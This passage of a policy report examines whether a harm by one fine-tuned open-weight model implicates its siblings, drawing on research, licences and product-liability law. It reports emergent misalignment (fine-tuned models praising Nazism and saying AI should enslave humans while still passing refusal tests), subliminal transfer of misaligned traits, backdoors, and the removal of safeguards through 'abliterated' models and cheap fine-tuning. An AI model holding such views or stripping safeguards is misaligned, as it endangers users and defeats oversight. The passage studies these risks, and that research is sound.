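Ancestry may be more useful for repairing models. Han and Takahashi computed one small safety add-on from the Llama chat model and attached it to each of the Llama derivatives. This raised their average safety score by 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. On Qwen models, the side effects on harmless requests and general ability were larger. The researchers tested the add-on only with fixed sets of requests, so it may be much less effective against someone who keeps trying new ones.

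### Faults that arise in one derivative

Fine-tuning can also produce harmful behaviour that appeared in neither the base model nor the fine-tuning data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But in conversations unrelated to code, it also praised Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

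The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained on secure code, or when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a course. They suspect the model learned the apparent intent behind the answers as well as the code.

This result gives no reason to suspect other derivatives of GPT-4o that did not have similar training. The misaligned version typically still refused explicit requests for harmful help, so a company that ran only the usual refusal tests could have passed it as safe.

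The effect is less common than the original experiment might suggest. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested twelve open-weight models, with two training runs for each kind of code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

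Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the task before it became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues had examined the same question in a smaller Qwen model and doubted that stopping early would work. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right, two developers could fine-tune the same base model on the same data and only the one who trained for longer would get a misaligned model.

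The base model still has some influence on whether a derivative becomes misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts how misaligned its answers will be afterwards. A base model can therefore be unusually prone to this failure without being misaligned itself. If one derivative of DeepSeek-V3.1 becomes misaligned after training on bad medical advice, it makes sense to test other derivatives trained on similarly narrow, faulty data. A derivative that summarises court judgments is a much lower priority.

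### Traits that pass between relatives

A derivative can also pick up a fault from a sibling by training on its outputs, even when those outputs look harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a GPT-4.1 nano model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except plain numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

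Misalignment spread in the same way, an effect the researchers call subliminal learning. They made a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 by training it on insecure code, had it write numbers, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A fresh GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to about 10 per cent of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate for the comparison models. When they instead trained a fresh GPT-4.1 on the misaligned model's solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only correct and innocent-looking ones, the rate was about 8 per cent.

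A simplified version of the mathematical argument shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and a small change *δ* to the weights changes the outputs by about *Jδ*, where *J* is a grid of numbers showing how sensitive each output is to each weight. The teacher acquired its trait through a change Δ, so its outputs differ from the student's by *J*Δ. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The inner product of that direction with Δ, which measures how far the two point the same way, is |*J*Δ|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. If the two models start from different weights, their grids differ and the guarantee no longer holds.

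The proof covers only a small step, but the experiments fit it well. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between models with different bases. Traits did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

A student model picks up a teacher model's preference much more readily when the two share a base, but a common base is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of experiments with small Pythia and OLMo models. When a Pythia teacher and student were copies of the same model, the student picked up the teacher's preference more strongly than every comparison model in 97 per cent of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35 percentage points.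 When their starting weights and the order of their training data both differed, this happened in 19 per cent of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. One of those students still gained 61 points, so a large transfer between models with different starting weights is rare but possible.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter. Tang and colleagues did find it with full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million weights. Much fine-tuning uses adapters, so the effect could matter in practice even if it doesn't occur when larger models are fully fine-tuned.

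Subliminal learning can pass a harmful trait from one sibling to another only if the second trains on the first's outputs. But developers often use one model to write training examples for another, and filtering those examples for harmful content may not remove the trait. After an incident, it would therefore be worth finding out which models trained on the faulty model's outputs and examining those with the same base most closely.

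### What the upstream developer can build in

An upstream developer can try to make a whole family of models safer before releasing the base model, for example by keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that derivatives don't inherit that knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* summarises an experiment, run by the institute with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, in which removing harmful data was over ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents.

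Filtering training data does not always work. Casper and colleagues cite an ineffective attempt to use it on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model line. They conclude from the studies so far that filtering gives lasting protection when a developer removes whole scientific or engineering subjects, but has not done so for niche scientific topics or for simpler tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can learn from very little data. Filtering also cannot stop a user from pasting the missing information into a conversation.

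Hacking is a particularly hard case because attackers and defenders both need programming skill and much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can make a model less useful to attackers without also making it less useful to defenders. Even if it can, a filtered model that was much more capable in general might still be better at hacking than an unfiltered predecessor.

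Filtering pretraining data also seems not to prevent emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Tice and colleagues, who pretrained models on four different selections of data. Models from all four selections became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the model that had behaved best beforehand.

Another approach is to train the base model to resist tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues first suppressed the dangerous knowledge in Llama-3-8B. They then repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning, measured how much of that knowledge came back, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. Each adjustment reduced a weighted sum of the danger left after the simulated attack and the loss of ordinary ability.

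After the 26 real attacks, the average score on the biological weapons questions was 35.2 per cent, compared with 64.9 per cent for RMU. For chemical weapons it was 27.1 per cent, close to what guessing would produce. But the model's score on other subjects dropped from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent in the biological version and from 68.2 to 56.5 per cent in the chemical one, and few developers would want to publish a model with losses that large.

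*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) reports a much smaller loss of ordinary performance. Its method trains the model against a second network that learns to produce harmful adapters. Across ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights, the method was up to 27.4 per cent more robust than earlier defences and reduced ordinary performance by less than 0.5 per cent. But many of the 52 attacks used in the tests rely only on prompts, so the overall result doesn't measure resistance to fine-tuning alone.

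The UK AI Security Institute reviewed tamper-resistant methods and reported that users could undo them in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this slow and expensive. That would still help against people with little money or skill.

The safeguards a developer built into the base model also affect how to interpret a later incident. If the developer effectively removed virology from the pretraining data and one derivative then gives expert help with viruses, that derivative probably learned virology in fine-tuning, and its siblings are unlikely to have the same knowledge. Without such filtering, the same incident would be a strong reason to suspect every model in the family.

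### Which harms are evidence about siblings

| Harm by one derivative | Evidence that siblings share the fault | Models to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge that the base also has | Strong | The whole family, and similarly capable models from other families |
| Dangerous knowledge added by fine-tuning | Weak | Models built from the derivative or trained on the same data |
| A backdoor in the base | Moderate to strong | All siblings, with many trials of the trigger |
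| A backdoor added by fine-tuning | Weak | Models built from the derivative or trained on the same data |
| A bias or false claim that the base also produces | Moderate | Siblings that do similar work |
| Failure to refuse | Weak | Siblings whose makers fine-tuned them in a similar way |
| Emergent misalignment | Weak | Siblings with similar data, and models trained on the derivative's outputs |

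For most of these harms, the quickest way to learn more about the siblings is to test the base model. Gemma itself had made the false allegation about Senator Blackburn, so it was reasonable to suspect its derivatives too. GPT-4chan's abuse came from its fine-tuning, so it was not a good reason to suspect its siblings. Testing the base can mislead when fine-tuning has removed refusals or caused emergent misalignment, because the base may pass every test while several derivatives fail for similar reasons.

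Many serious harms require a model that both has dangerous knowledge and fails to refuse. If a fine-tuned model hosted on a company's own servers helps someone make a weapon, its siblings may have the same knowledge and still be safe to offer, because they refuse such requests and users cannot alter their weights. If the weights are open, anyone can repeat the fine-tuning that removed the refusals, so the base model's knowledge largely determines how dangerous any sibling could become. Withdrawing the siblings would then achieve little if the base model stayed available.

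## What can a developer still restrict once derivatives exist?

A developer can stop any derivative that runs on its own servers. Once the weights are public, it can make new copies harder to get, warn the people who have built on the model and ask model hubs to take versions down. Some licences also let it order a user who has broken the terms to delete the model. But the best-known licences for open-weight models do not let a developer withdraw one derivative just because another caused harm, and courts might not enforce much of what the licences allow.

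### Models on a company's own servers

The strongest measure is to suspend a fine-tuned model or the customer's account. This works immediately and needs no one else's cooperation. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe a political group that used OpenAI's model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, who was running for US president. OpenAI banned the chatbot developer's account for breaking its usage policies.

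Such policies mostly deal with one user at a time. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies a user after confirming a violation, may restrict the account after repeated violations, and lets the user appeal. A customer whose model only shares a base with a harmful one has not committed a violation, so this process would not apply. Google runs the servers, so it could still switch off that customer's model, but it would need to rely on another part of its contract or accept a dispute.

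A suspension also affects only the route that the company closes. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* reported that Google left the API open when it removed Gemma from AI Studio. Other companies may also be running the same model. Databricks, which sells data and AI services, offers its customers the Kimi models of the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, under terms that allow it to suspend or terminate access immediately. After an incident, Moonshot would have to ask Databricks and every other host to cut off access.

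The company also has to notice the harm, and monitoring for it means examining customers' requests, which may be confidential. Henderson and Lemley found that models did not refuse requests for medical, legal or financial advice, even when the companies' terms prohibited them.

### Gating downloads and warning developers

The developer of an open-weight model can take down the official copy or gate it by requiring people to log in and accept terms before downloading. This stops or slows new users who go to the official page, and it also affects people who download an adapter but do not yet have its base model. It does not affect existing copies or mirrors. Qwen's own team published very few of the GGUF versions of Qwen models, so gating the official ones would leave nearly all the GGUF versions available.

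A warning can reach developers whose copies of the model nobody else can change or remove, and it works best if it includes a test for the fault. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 people who fine-tune image generators and share them online. They generally supported rules against explicit harms but had no clear way to check that their own models were safe. Telling them that the base model may be faulty would not help them much unless the warning included prompts that reveal the fault, which they could run on their own models.

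A backdoor makes this harder, because publishing the trigger also tells attackers how to use it. The developer could first tell the hubs and the makers of the most popular derivatives, then publish the trigger after giving them time to act. Until then, everyone else would remain exposed without knowing it.

Recipients of a warning also have to be willing and able to act on it. Someone who removed a model's safeguards on purpose will ignore it. *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley's advice to companies that use open-weight models, recommends checking where modified weights came from and planning for a model to become unavailable. A company that had done both could probably replace a suspect model quickly.

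### Asking hubs to remove models

A hub can remove a derivative from its own servers regardless of who owns the rights to it, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan. Kang and colleagues note that hubs' policies let them restrict or remove models they consider likely to cause harm. That case is easier to make against a model built for abuse than against related models that nobody has tested. The upstream developer can supply evidence, but the hub decides whether to act on it.

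Removing a model from a hub doesn't remove copies shared elsewhere. In Kang and colleagues' study, 12 of the 19 participants shared their models on private servers on the chat service Discord, and six of those 12 shared them nowhere else. The researchers recruited partly through Discord, so the proportion among all such developers is probably lower. But no hub can remove the models on those servers, and the upstream developer may not know they exist.

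In March 2023, when unofficial copies of its LLaMA model were circulating, Meta sent takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. This US law lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing copies. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the requests.

### Ending a licence: the Gemma terms

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to the Gemma models before Gemma 4, give Google unusually broad rights over derivatives. The April 2024 version also contains the clauses on derivatives, restriction and termination, so they were almost certainly in force when Gemma generated the false allegation about Senator Blackburn.

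Gemma's terms define "Model Derivatives" to include any modification of Gemma, any work based on it, and any other model trained on Gemma's outputs, or on patterns in its weights, to perform similarly to Gemma. A Llama model trained to imitate Gemma would therefore count, although it contains none of Gemma's weights. A Llama model trained on a few thousand of Gemma's translations might not count if its developer wanted a translator and was not trying to reproduce Gemma. Gemma's outputs themselves are not derivatives.

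Anyone who distributes a derivative has to mark the files they changed, give recipients a copy of the terms, and include the use restrictions in their own agreement with users. In principle, the restrictions therefore apply to each later developer.

Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that the use violates the terms, so it would not have to prove a violation first. But Google cannot reach a file on someone else's laptop. The clause is useful mainly where Google runs the model itself, although it might also strengthen a request to another host.

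Google can end the Gemma agreement if a user breaches any of its terms. The user must then stop using and distributing Gemma and delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives that they possess or control.

Suppose one company fine-tunes Gemma 3 to write phishing emails, while another fine-tunes it to sort customers' emails into folders. The terms prohibit phishing, so Google could end its agreement with the first company, which would then have to delete all its Gemma derivatives, including harmless ones. The second company could keep its model because it has not breached its own agreement with Google. The first company's phishing would not give Google reasonable grounds to restrict the email sorter, since it isn't evidence that the second company is violating the terms. That might change if the second company also sold a tool for writing marketing emails and there were signs that its customers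 were using it for fraud.

Even the derivative that caused the harm may not have breached the terms. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which is part of the terms, prohibits defamatory content, but under a heading about content intended to misinform or mislead. A developer whose model accidentally invents an accusation could argue that the prohibition does not apply. Google could reply that the policy separately prohibits output that violates any individual's rights, and it is not obvious who would win.

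Google also reserves the right to update the policy. After an incident, it could prohibit a particular use, such as answering questions about real people without checking sources. Anyone who continued that use would arguably be in breach, even if their own model had caused no harm. This is the closest the terms come to restricting the whole family, and it would cover only the dangerous use, so the email sorter would be unaffected. But many developers would never hear of the change, and a court might refuse to apply it to people who had accepted the earlier version.

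### What Google gave up with Gemma 4

On 2 April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), people had by then downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google wanted to let developers build on Gemma without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

Apache 2.0 gives everyone a permanent, irrevocable copyright licence to use, change and share the model. People who share it must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the licence's broad rights leave no room for a developer to add restrictions on use. Apache 2.0 also grants a patent licence, which a user loses by suing over patents in the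 model but not by causing harm.

Google therefore cannot use the licence to make anyone delete a Gemma 4 derivative, no matter how they use the derivative. It also has no claim under the licence over models that others train to imitate Gemma 4.

This changes very little for related versions that have caused no harm, since the old terms gave Google no right to withdraw them either. It matters more for versions whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards. The older policy prohibits attempts to override or circumvent safety filters, so Google could at least tell Hugging Face that a Gemma 3 version with its safeguards removed probably breaks its licence. For a Gemma 4 version altered in the same way, Google can only appeal to Hugging Face's own rules.

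### Other current licences

| Licence | Limits on use | When the developer can end it | What the user must then delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Terms (before Gemma 4) | A use policy and the law | After a breach | Gemma and all derivatives the user holds |
| Llama 4 | A use policy and the law | After a breach; it also ends if the user sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their rights | The "Llama Materials" |
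| Kimi K3 | The law, plus conditions for large businesses | No termination clause | No deletion clause |
| Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4) | None | Only the patent licence ends, if the user sues over patents | Nothing |

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) is less clear than Gemma's terms about what users must delete. The deletion requirement covers "Llama Materials", meaning Meta's model and documentation, and users own their modifications under the licence. But the definition includes any portion of the model, and a fine-tuned Llama consists largely of Meta's weights, so Meta could argue that the user has to delete the fine-tuned model too.

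Meta's licence also requires anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to make another model, and then distributes that model, to begin its name with "Llama". This helps with tracing, because a search of a hub for that name would find every derivative whose maker complied, including models from other families trained on Llama's outputs.

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 has no safety policy. Its main conditions are commercial, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, describes how Moonshot has tightened them. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required large businesses to display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a business must also sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or its derivatives commercially if it sells access to language models and has, with its affiliates, earned more than $20 million in a year.

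Moonshot presumably added this condition to make money, but it could be more useful after an incident than a public safety policy. On the day he wrote about the release, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. Moonshot could negotiate with a few large hosts and require each one, by contract, to suspend a faulty model. That requirement would be much easier to enforce than terms addressed to anyone who downloads a file.

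Most popular models have fewer restrictions than Gemma 3 or Llama. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4 per cent had permissive open-source licences and only 21.2 per cent had a use policy. Alibaba has written a use policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Several large developers have also moved towards permissive licences. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that DeepSeek's recent models use the permissive MIT licence and that Nvidia is replacing its own licence with OpenMDW 1.1, which the Linux Foundation released in May 2026. Users lose their rights under OpenMDW if they sue over alleged infringement by the model, but not if they use the model dangerously.

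### Whether copyright covers weights

All these licences assume that the developer has legal rights in the weights, which is doubtful, at least in the United States. Copyright protects works by human authors, and although people design the training, an automated process sets the weights. Henderson and Lemley therefore think weights are probably not copyrightable, though no court has settled the question. Even if a court found a human author, they expect it to treat the weights as functional, like a method or a machine part, and copyright does not protect function.

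If copyright does not protect model weights, someone who copies them does not need the developer's permission and loses nothing when the developer ends their licence. Takedown requests like Meta's would have no basis either, because they depend on owning a copyright. Google would also have given up less with Gemma 4 than the change of licence suggests.

The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who clicked "I Accept" on Meta's download page probably did, but someone who got a derivative from a mirror may never have seen the terms. The Gemma terms are written to bind anyone who uses the model, wherever they obtained it. Chae and colleagues point out that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without giving users proper notice. Henderson and Lemley add that federal copyright law can override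 a contract claim that mainly restricts copying.

Even if copyright protected the weights, a developer might not be able to sue for infringement over every breach of the licence. US courts allow an infringement claim when a user breaks a condition of a copyright licence, but only a contract claim when the user breaks an additional promise. A rule against giving medical advice has little to do with copying, so a court might well treat it as a promise.

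Henderson and Lemley, writing in 2024, knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, even with clear evidence of misuse. They partly welcome the weakness of these terms because it limits companies' power to create legal duties by posting a web page, but they recognise that useful safety terms could fail along with the rest. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses to prohibit, and developers to rely more on technical measures.

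*Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that companies use contracts for AI services to gain exclusive control over what a model has learned, which copyright law deliberately leaves unowned. It also argues that courts should hesitate before enforcing these contracts. A judge would probably be more sympathetic to a recall after a dangerous fault than to a ban on competing models. But a developer that had used the same contract for both purposes might struggle to convince a court that safety was the real concern.

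Other countries may protect weights differently. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, against a company that had used Douyin's model for turning selfies into cartoon characters. According to The National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court refused to protect the model's structure and weights under copyright law but protected them under unfair competition law. The ruling could help a Chinese developer against a commercial rival, but it would be much less useful against a hobbyist or someone who had received the weights under an open licence.

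### Withholding the next release

A developer can refuse to publish its next model, regardless of the law. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that licences are so hard to enforce that access to the weights is the more pressing concern. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also notes that a licence cannot physically prevent misuse once anyone can download the model.

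Withholding a new model prevents all derivatives of it, but does not affect the model family that caused the harm. Withholding makes most sense if the fault came from training data or methods the developer was about to reuse. If the fault came from one outsider's fine-tuning, withholding the new model would achieve little unless it would be more dangerous than the old one after the same fine-tuning.

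Delaying the next version can even make things worse, because developers who have built on a faulty base need a replacement, and the next version may be the best one. If Google had found and fixed the cause of Gemma's false allegations, publishing the corrected model quickly would probably have persuaded more people to stop using the old one than any legal threat.

### Finding the derivatives

To warn people who have built on its model, a developer must first find them, and the easiest place to look is a hub's records. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a model's base in the model card, the page that describes the model, and the hub uses these entries to list each base's derivatives. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on the hub and found that 29.6 per cent named a base model. Some of the others are base models themselves, so the share of derivatives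 with no declared base must be lower than 70.4 per cent, but the records do not show how much lower.

The training data was named for only 7.1 per cent of the models. When the fault came from a poisoned dataset, the developer therefore cannot look up which other models were trained on it.

Licence records are also often missing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) identified 188,976 models with no licence information and 128,157 with it. Its method predicts the missing licences. A developer could use these predictions to decide whom to contact first, but not to prove what anyone agreed to.

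Restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on each other's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that derivatives often have more permissive licences than the models they came from, and that model cards get shorter from one generation to the next. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed licences from models into applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that in 35.5 per cent of cases where an application used a model, the application's licence dropped restrictive clauses.

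These audits depend on what people disclose. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) could follow licences only for models that declare their training data, and it leaves open whether the makers of those models comply better or worse than other developers. If somebody relabels a Gemma 3 derivative as MIT-licensed, the next developer may build on it in good faith, unaware that Google's restrictions apply. Google would then have trouble finding that developer, and more trouble arguing that they had accepted its terms.

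If the derivative's weights are public, anyone can test its ancestry without relying on the model card. A simple test is to calculate the correlation between the same grid of weights in two models. If different companies trained the models separately, the correlation should be close to zero. Chance alone would typically produce a value of about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of weights, or roughly 0.0002 for a grid of 4,096 by 4,096. If the second grid is instead *B* + Δ, where *B* is the base and Δ is an unrelated change 5 per cent as large, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999. Fine-tuning would have to change the weights enormously before a derivative became hard to tell apart from a separately trained model.

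Practical tests, such as the Witness Overlap method for merged models, are more complicated, partly because someone can reorder a model's internal units without changing its behaviour, so that a simple comparison misses the match. Courts may accept this kind of evidence. In the Douyin case, the judges relied on a comparison that found the two models' structure and internal data nearly identical, and the defendant gave no evidence of substantial differences. Comparing weights does not work for a model that learned only from another's outputs, even though the Gemma terms may count it as a derivative.

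It also does not work when the maker keeps the weights private. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a tool for programmers, launched Composer 2 as its own model without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer found out within hours by looking at the data Cursor's software was sending, where the model's internal name contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". The previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of inspection, and Cursor soon blocked it again, so the discovery depended partly on luck.

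Cursor quickly confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, and said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind the model. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the announcement "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Kimi K2.5's licence requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently, and Cursor's reported revenue was above that. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that Moonshot first raised concerns about a possible licence violation, but later confirmed that Cursor had used the model through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

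Moonshot's first reaction suggests that at least some of its staff did not know about one of the most prominent derivatives of its model. If Kimi K2.5 had turned out to contain a backdoor, a search of Hugging Face would not have led Moonshot to Cursor. Fireworks AI was running the model, so it would have known that Cursor was using it. After an incident, a developer should therefore search the hubs and also ask the large hosts which customers have built on the affected base model.

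### How much is already out of reach

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report from the American broadcaster NPR, found more than 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. These are derivatives whose makers have deliberately removed a model's refusals. The CBS News count was higher, so the figure depends on when and how one searches.

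The Financial Times reported on the same practice in 2026, in an article that The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created a popular tool for altering models, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which users had downloaded 13 million times. A few popular models probably account for most of those downloads. Weidmann also said that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, too soon for any process that begins with a report of harm to have prevented it.

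These figures do not show how many people have used an altered model to hurt anyone, and the evidence of misuse that NPR found was mostly anecdotal. One example was an unverified claim, made in a chat room for Islamic State supporters, that someone had used an uncensored model to research explosives. NPR also describes legitimate uses, such as security research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police. A hub that removed all 6,000 models would take them away from these users too, while people who already had copies could keep them.

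The companies that commented did not promise to pursue the copies. Google told the Financial Times that such alterations were a known problem for all open models and pointed to its pre-release safety testing. GitHub said it prohibits content that directly supports active attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because the code has educational value. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his tool available in case hubs removed altered models.

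### The same risk in hosted fine-tuning

One reply is that closed models carry some of the same risk if customers can fine-tune them. Henderson and Lemley point out that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid a commercial model's safety training for less than a dollar through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. They also note that safeguards become easier to remove as a company gives customers more ways to customise a model. While it is running, a closed model with its safeguards removed can do as much harm as an equally capable open one.

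Harm can start easily, but a company that hosts the fine-tuned models has far better ways to stop it. It can identify other customers who fine-tuned on similar data, test their models and suspend only those that fail. It can also block the same kind of training for everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model would need the cooperation of everyone with a copy. The more serious problem for hosted services is fine-tuning that looks harmless to the company, as in the covert fine-tuning of GPT-4. OpenAI could have switched that model off in seconds, but it would first have had to know what the model could do.

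## How do product-safety rules treat the relatives of a harmful product?

When a pacemaker, an aircraft or a drug proves dangerous, courts and regulators are most willing to assume that related products share the fault if they have the same design and a failure could kill someone. For products that are only similar, they usually want more evidence or choose a milder measure, such as an inspection or a warning. Parts of these rules fit AI quite well, though nobody wrote them for fine-tuned models.

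### Pacemakers from the same series

Around 2000, surgeons in Germany fitted two patients with the same type of pacemaker. In 2005 the importer told doctors that a seal in these devices might degrade and drain the battery early, according to Lincoln Daily News' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery*. The importer advised doctors to consider replacing the pacemakers and offered new ones free, but contested the bills for the operations. Both patients had the surgery, and their health insurer sued the importer, by then part of Boston Scientific.

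The insurer relied on expert evidence that this type of pacemaker was 17 to 20 times as likely as normal to fail early, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*. The company replied that nobody had found a fault in these two pacemakers, but by then both had been destroyed without being tested, as Courthouse News reported. The company's argument was still better than it may sound, because most pacemakers of this type could have been sound. If one ordinary pacemaker in 1,000 failed early, 17 to 20 in 1,000 of this type would, and the other 980 or so patients would have a device that worked.

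In a case referred by Germany's highest civil court, the European Court of Justice (2015) ruled that a pacemaker can be defective merely because others of its type fail unusually often. Under EU law, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people may reasonably expect. *Don't skip a beat*, a legal commentary on the case, quotes the court's reasoning that what the public at large may expect depends on the product's purpose and the people who use it. Pacemaker patients are vulnerable and depend on the device, so they may expect a particularly high level of safety, and a fault has an "abnormal potential for damage". If products like these have a potential defect, a judge may therefore classify everything in the same group or production series as defective, without proof that the device in question is faulty.

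In effect, the court treated the increased risk as the defect. A patient whose pacemaker is 17 times as likely as normal to stop early is less safe than she could expect to be, even if her own device would have worked for years.

The ruling made the company liable for the operations. The case also involved a type of defibrillator, an implant that shocks the heart back into a normal rhythm, whose magnetic switch could stick. The manufacturer had recommended deactivating the switch, and the court left German judges to decide whether that was enough or whether patients needed a new device. So even when a whole series shares a fault, the remedy may be to disable one function. A company could similarly remove web access from a group of hosted models and leave the models in service.

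*Don't skip a beat* criticises the court for giving too much weight to the manufacturer's recommendation and too little to the doctors' judgement. A company that can lower its own bill by recommending a cheaper fix has an incentive to recommend it. The same problem arises when an AI developer decides which of its own models to withdraw.

West (2015) stressed in *Defective Products* that the court had confined the ruling to products with a special function, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage, but expected lawyers to try to extend it. So if one toaster in a batch has a loose handle, the owner of another toaster from that batch still has to prove that its handle is loose too. The limit makes sense because the owner can easily examine the toaster. Examining a pacemaker usually requires surgery, and a defective one could fail inside the patient before anyone proves the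 defect.

### The EU's new wording

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the law that the court applied. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The pacemaker rule appears in recital 30, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the binding articles. Under this recital, a court should be able to find a product defective without establishing an actual defect if the product belongs to "the same production series as a product already proven to be defective". The recital links this rule to products with particularly high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices.

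The new wording is narrower than the ruling. The court accepted a potential defect, while the recital requires a proven defect in at least one product. The court also referred to a "group" as well as a production series, and the recital mentions only the series. A lawyer could perhaps argue that models fine-tuned from the same base are a group, but "production series" suggests items that a manufacturer meant to be the same. But the directive is also meant to reflect the court's recent decisions, so judges may conclude that the legislators did not intend to narrow the rule.

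Under recital 34 and Article 7, a court must take into account any recall or similar safety measure, whether an authority or a company ordered it, but the measure does not in itself create a presumption of a defect. If a company suspended forty siblings of a harmful model while it tested them, a person injured by one of the forty could cite the suspension in court but would still need other evidence. This seems right to the extent that it encourages caution. If a recall counted as proof of a defect, companies would have a reason to delay recalling anything they were unsure about.

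The directive's rule on technical complexity may help people injured by AI more than its rule on production series. If complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court should presume the defect exists once the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such complexity. Test results showing the same dangerous error in the base model and several other models fine-tuned from it could help a claimant meet this lower standard.

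The directive compensates only for death, injury, and damage to property or data. Someone Gemma falsely accused of a crime would normally need to rely on other law. Compensation also comes after the harm, and it does not by itself take any related product out of use.

### Aircraft of the same design

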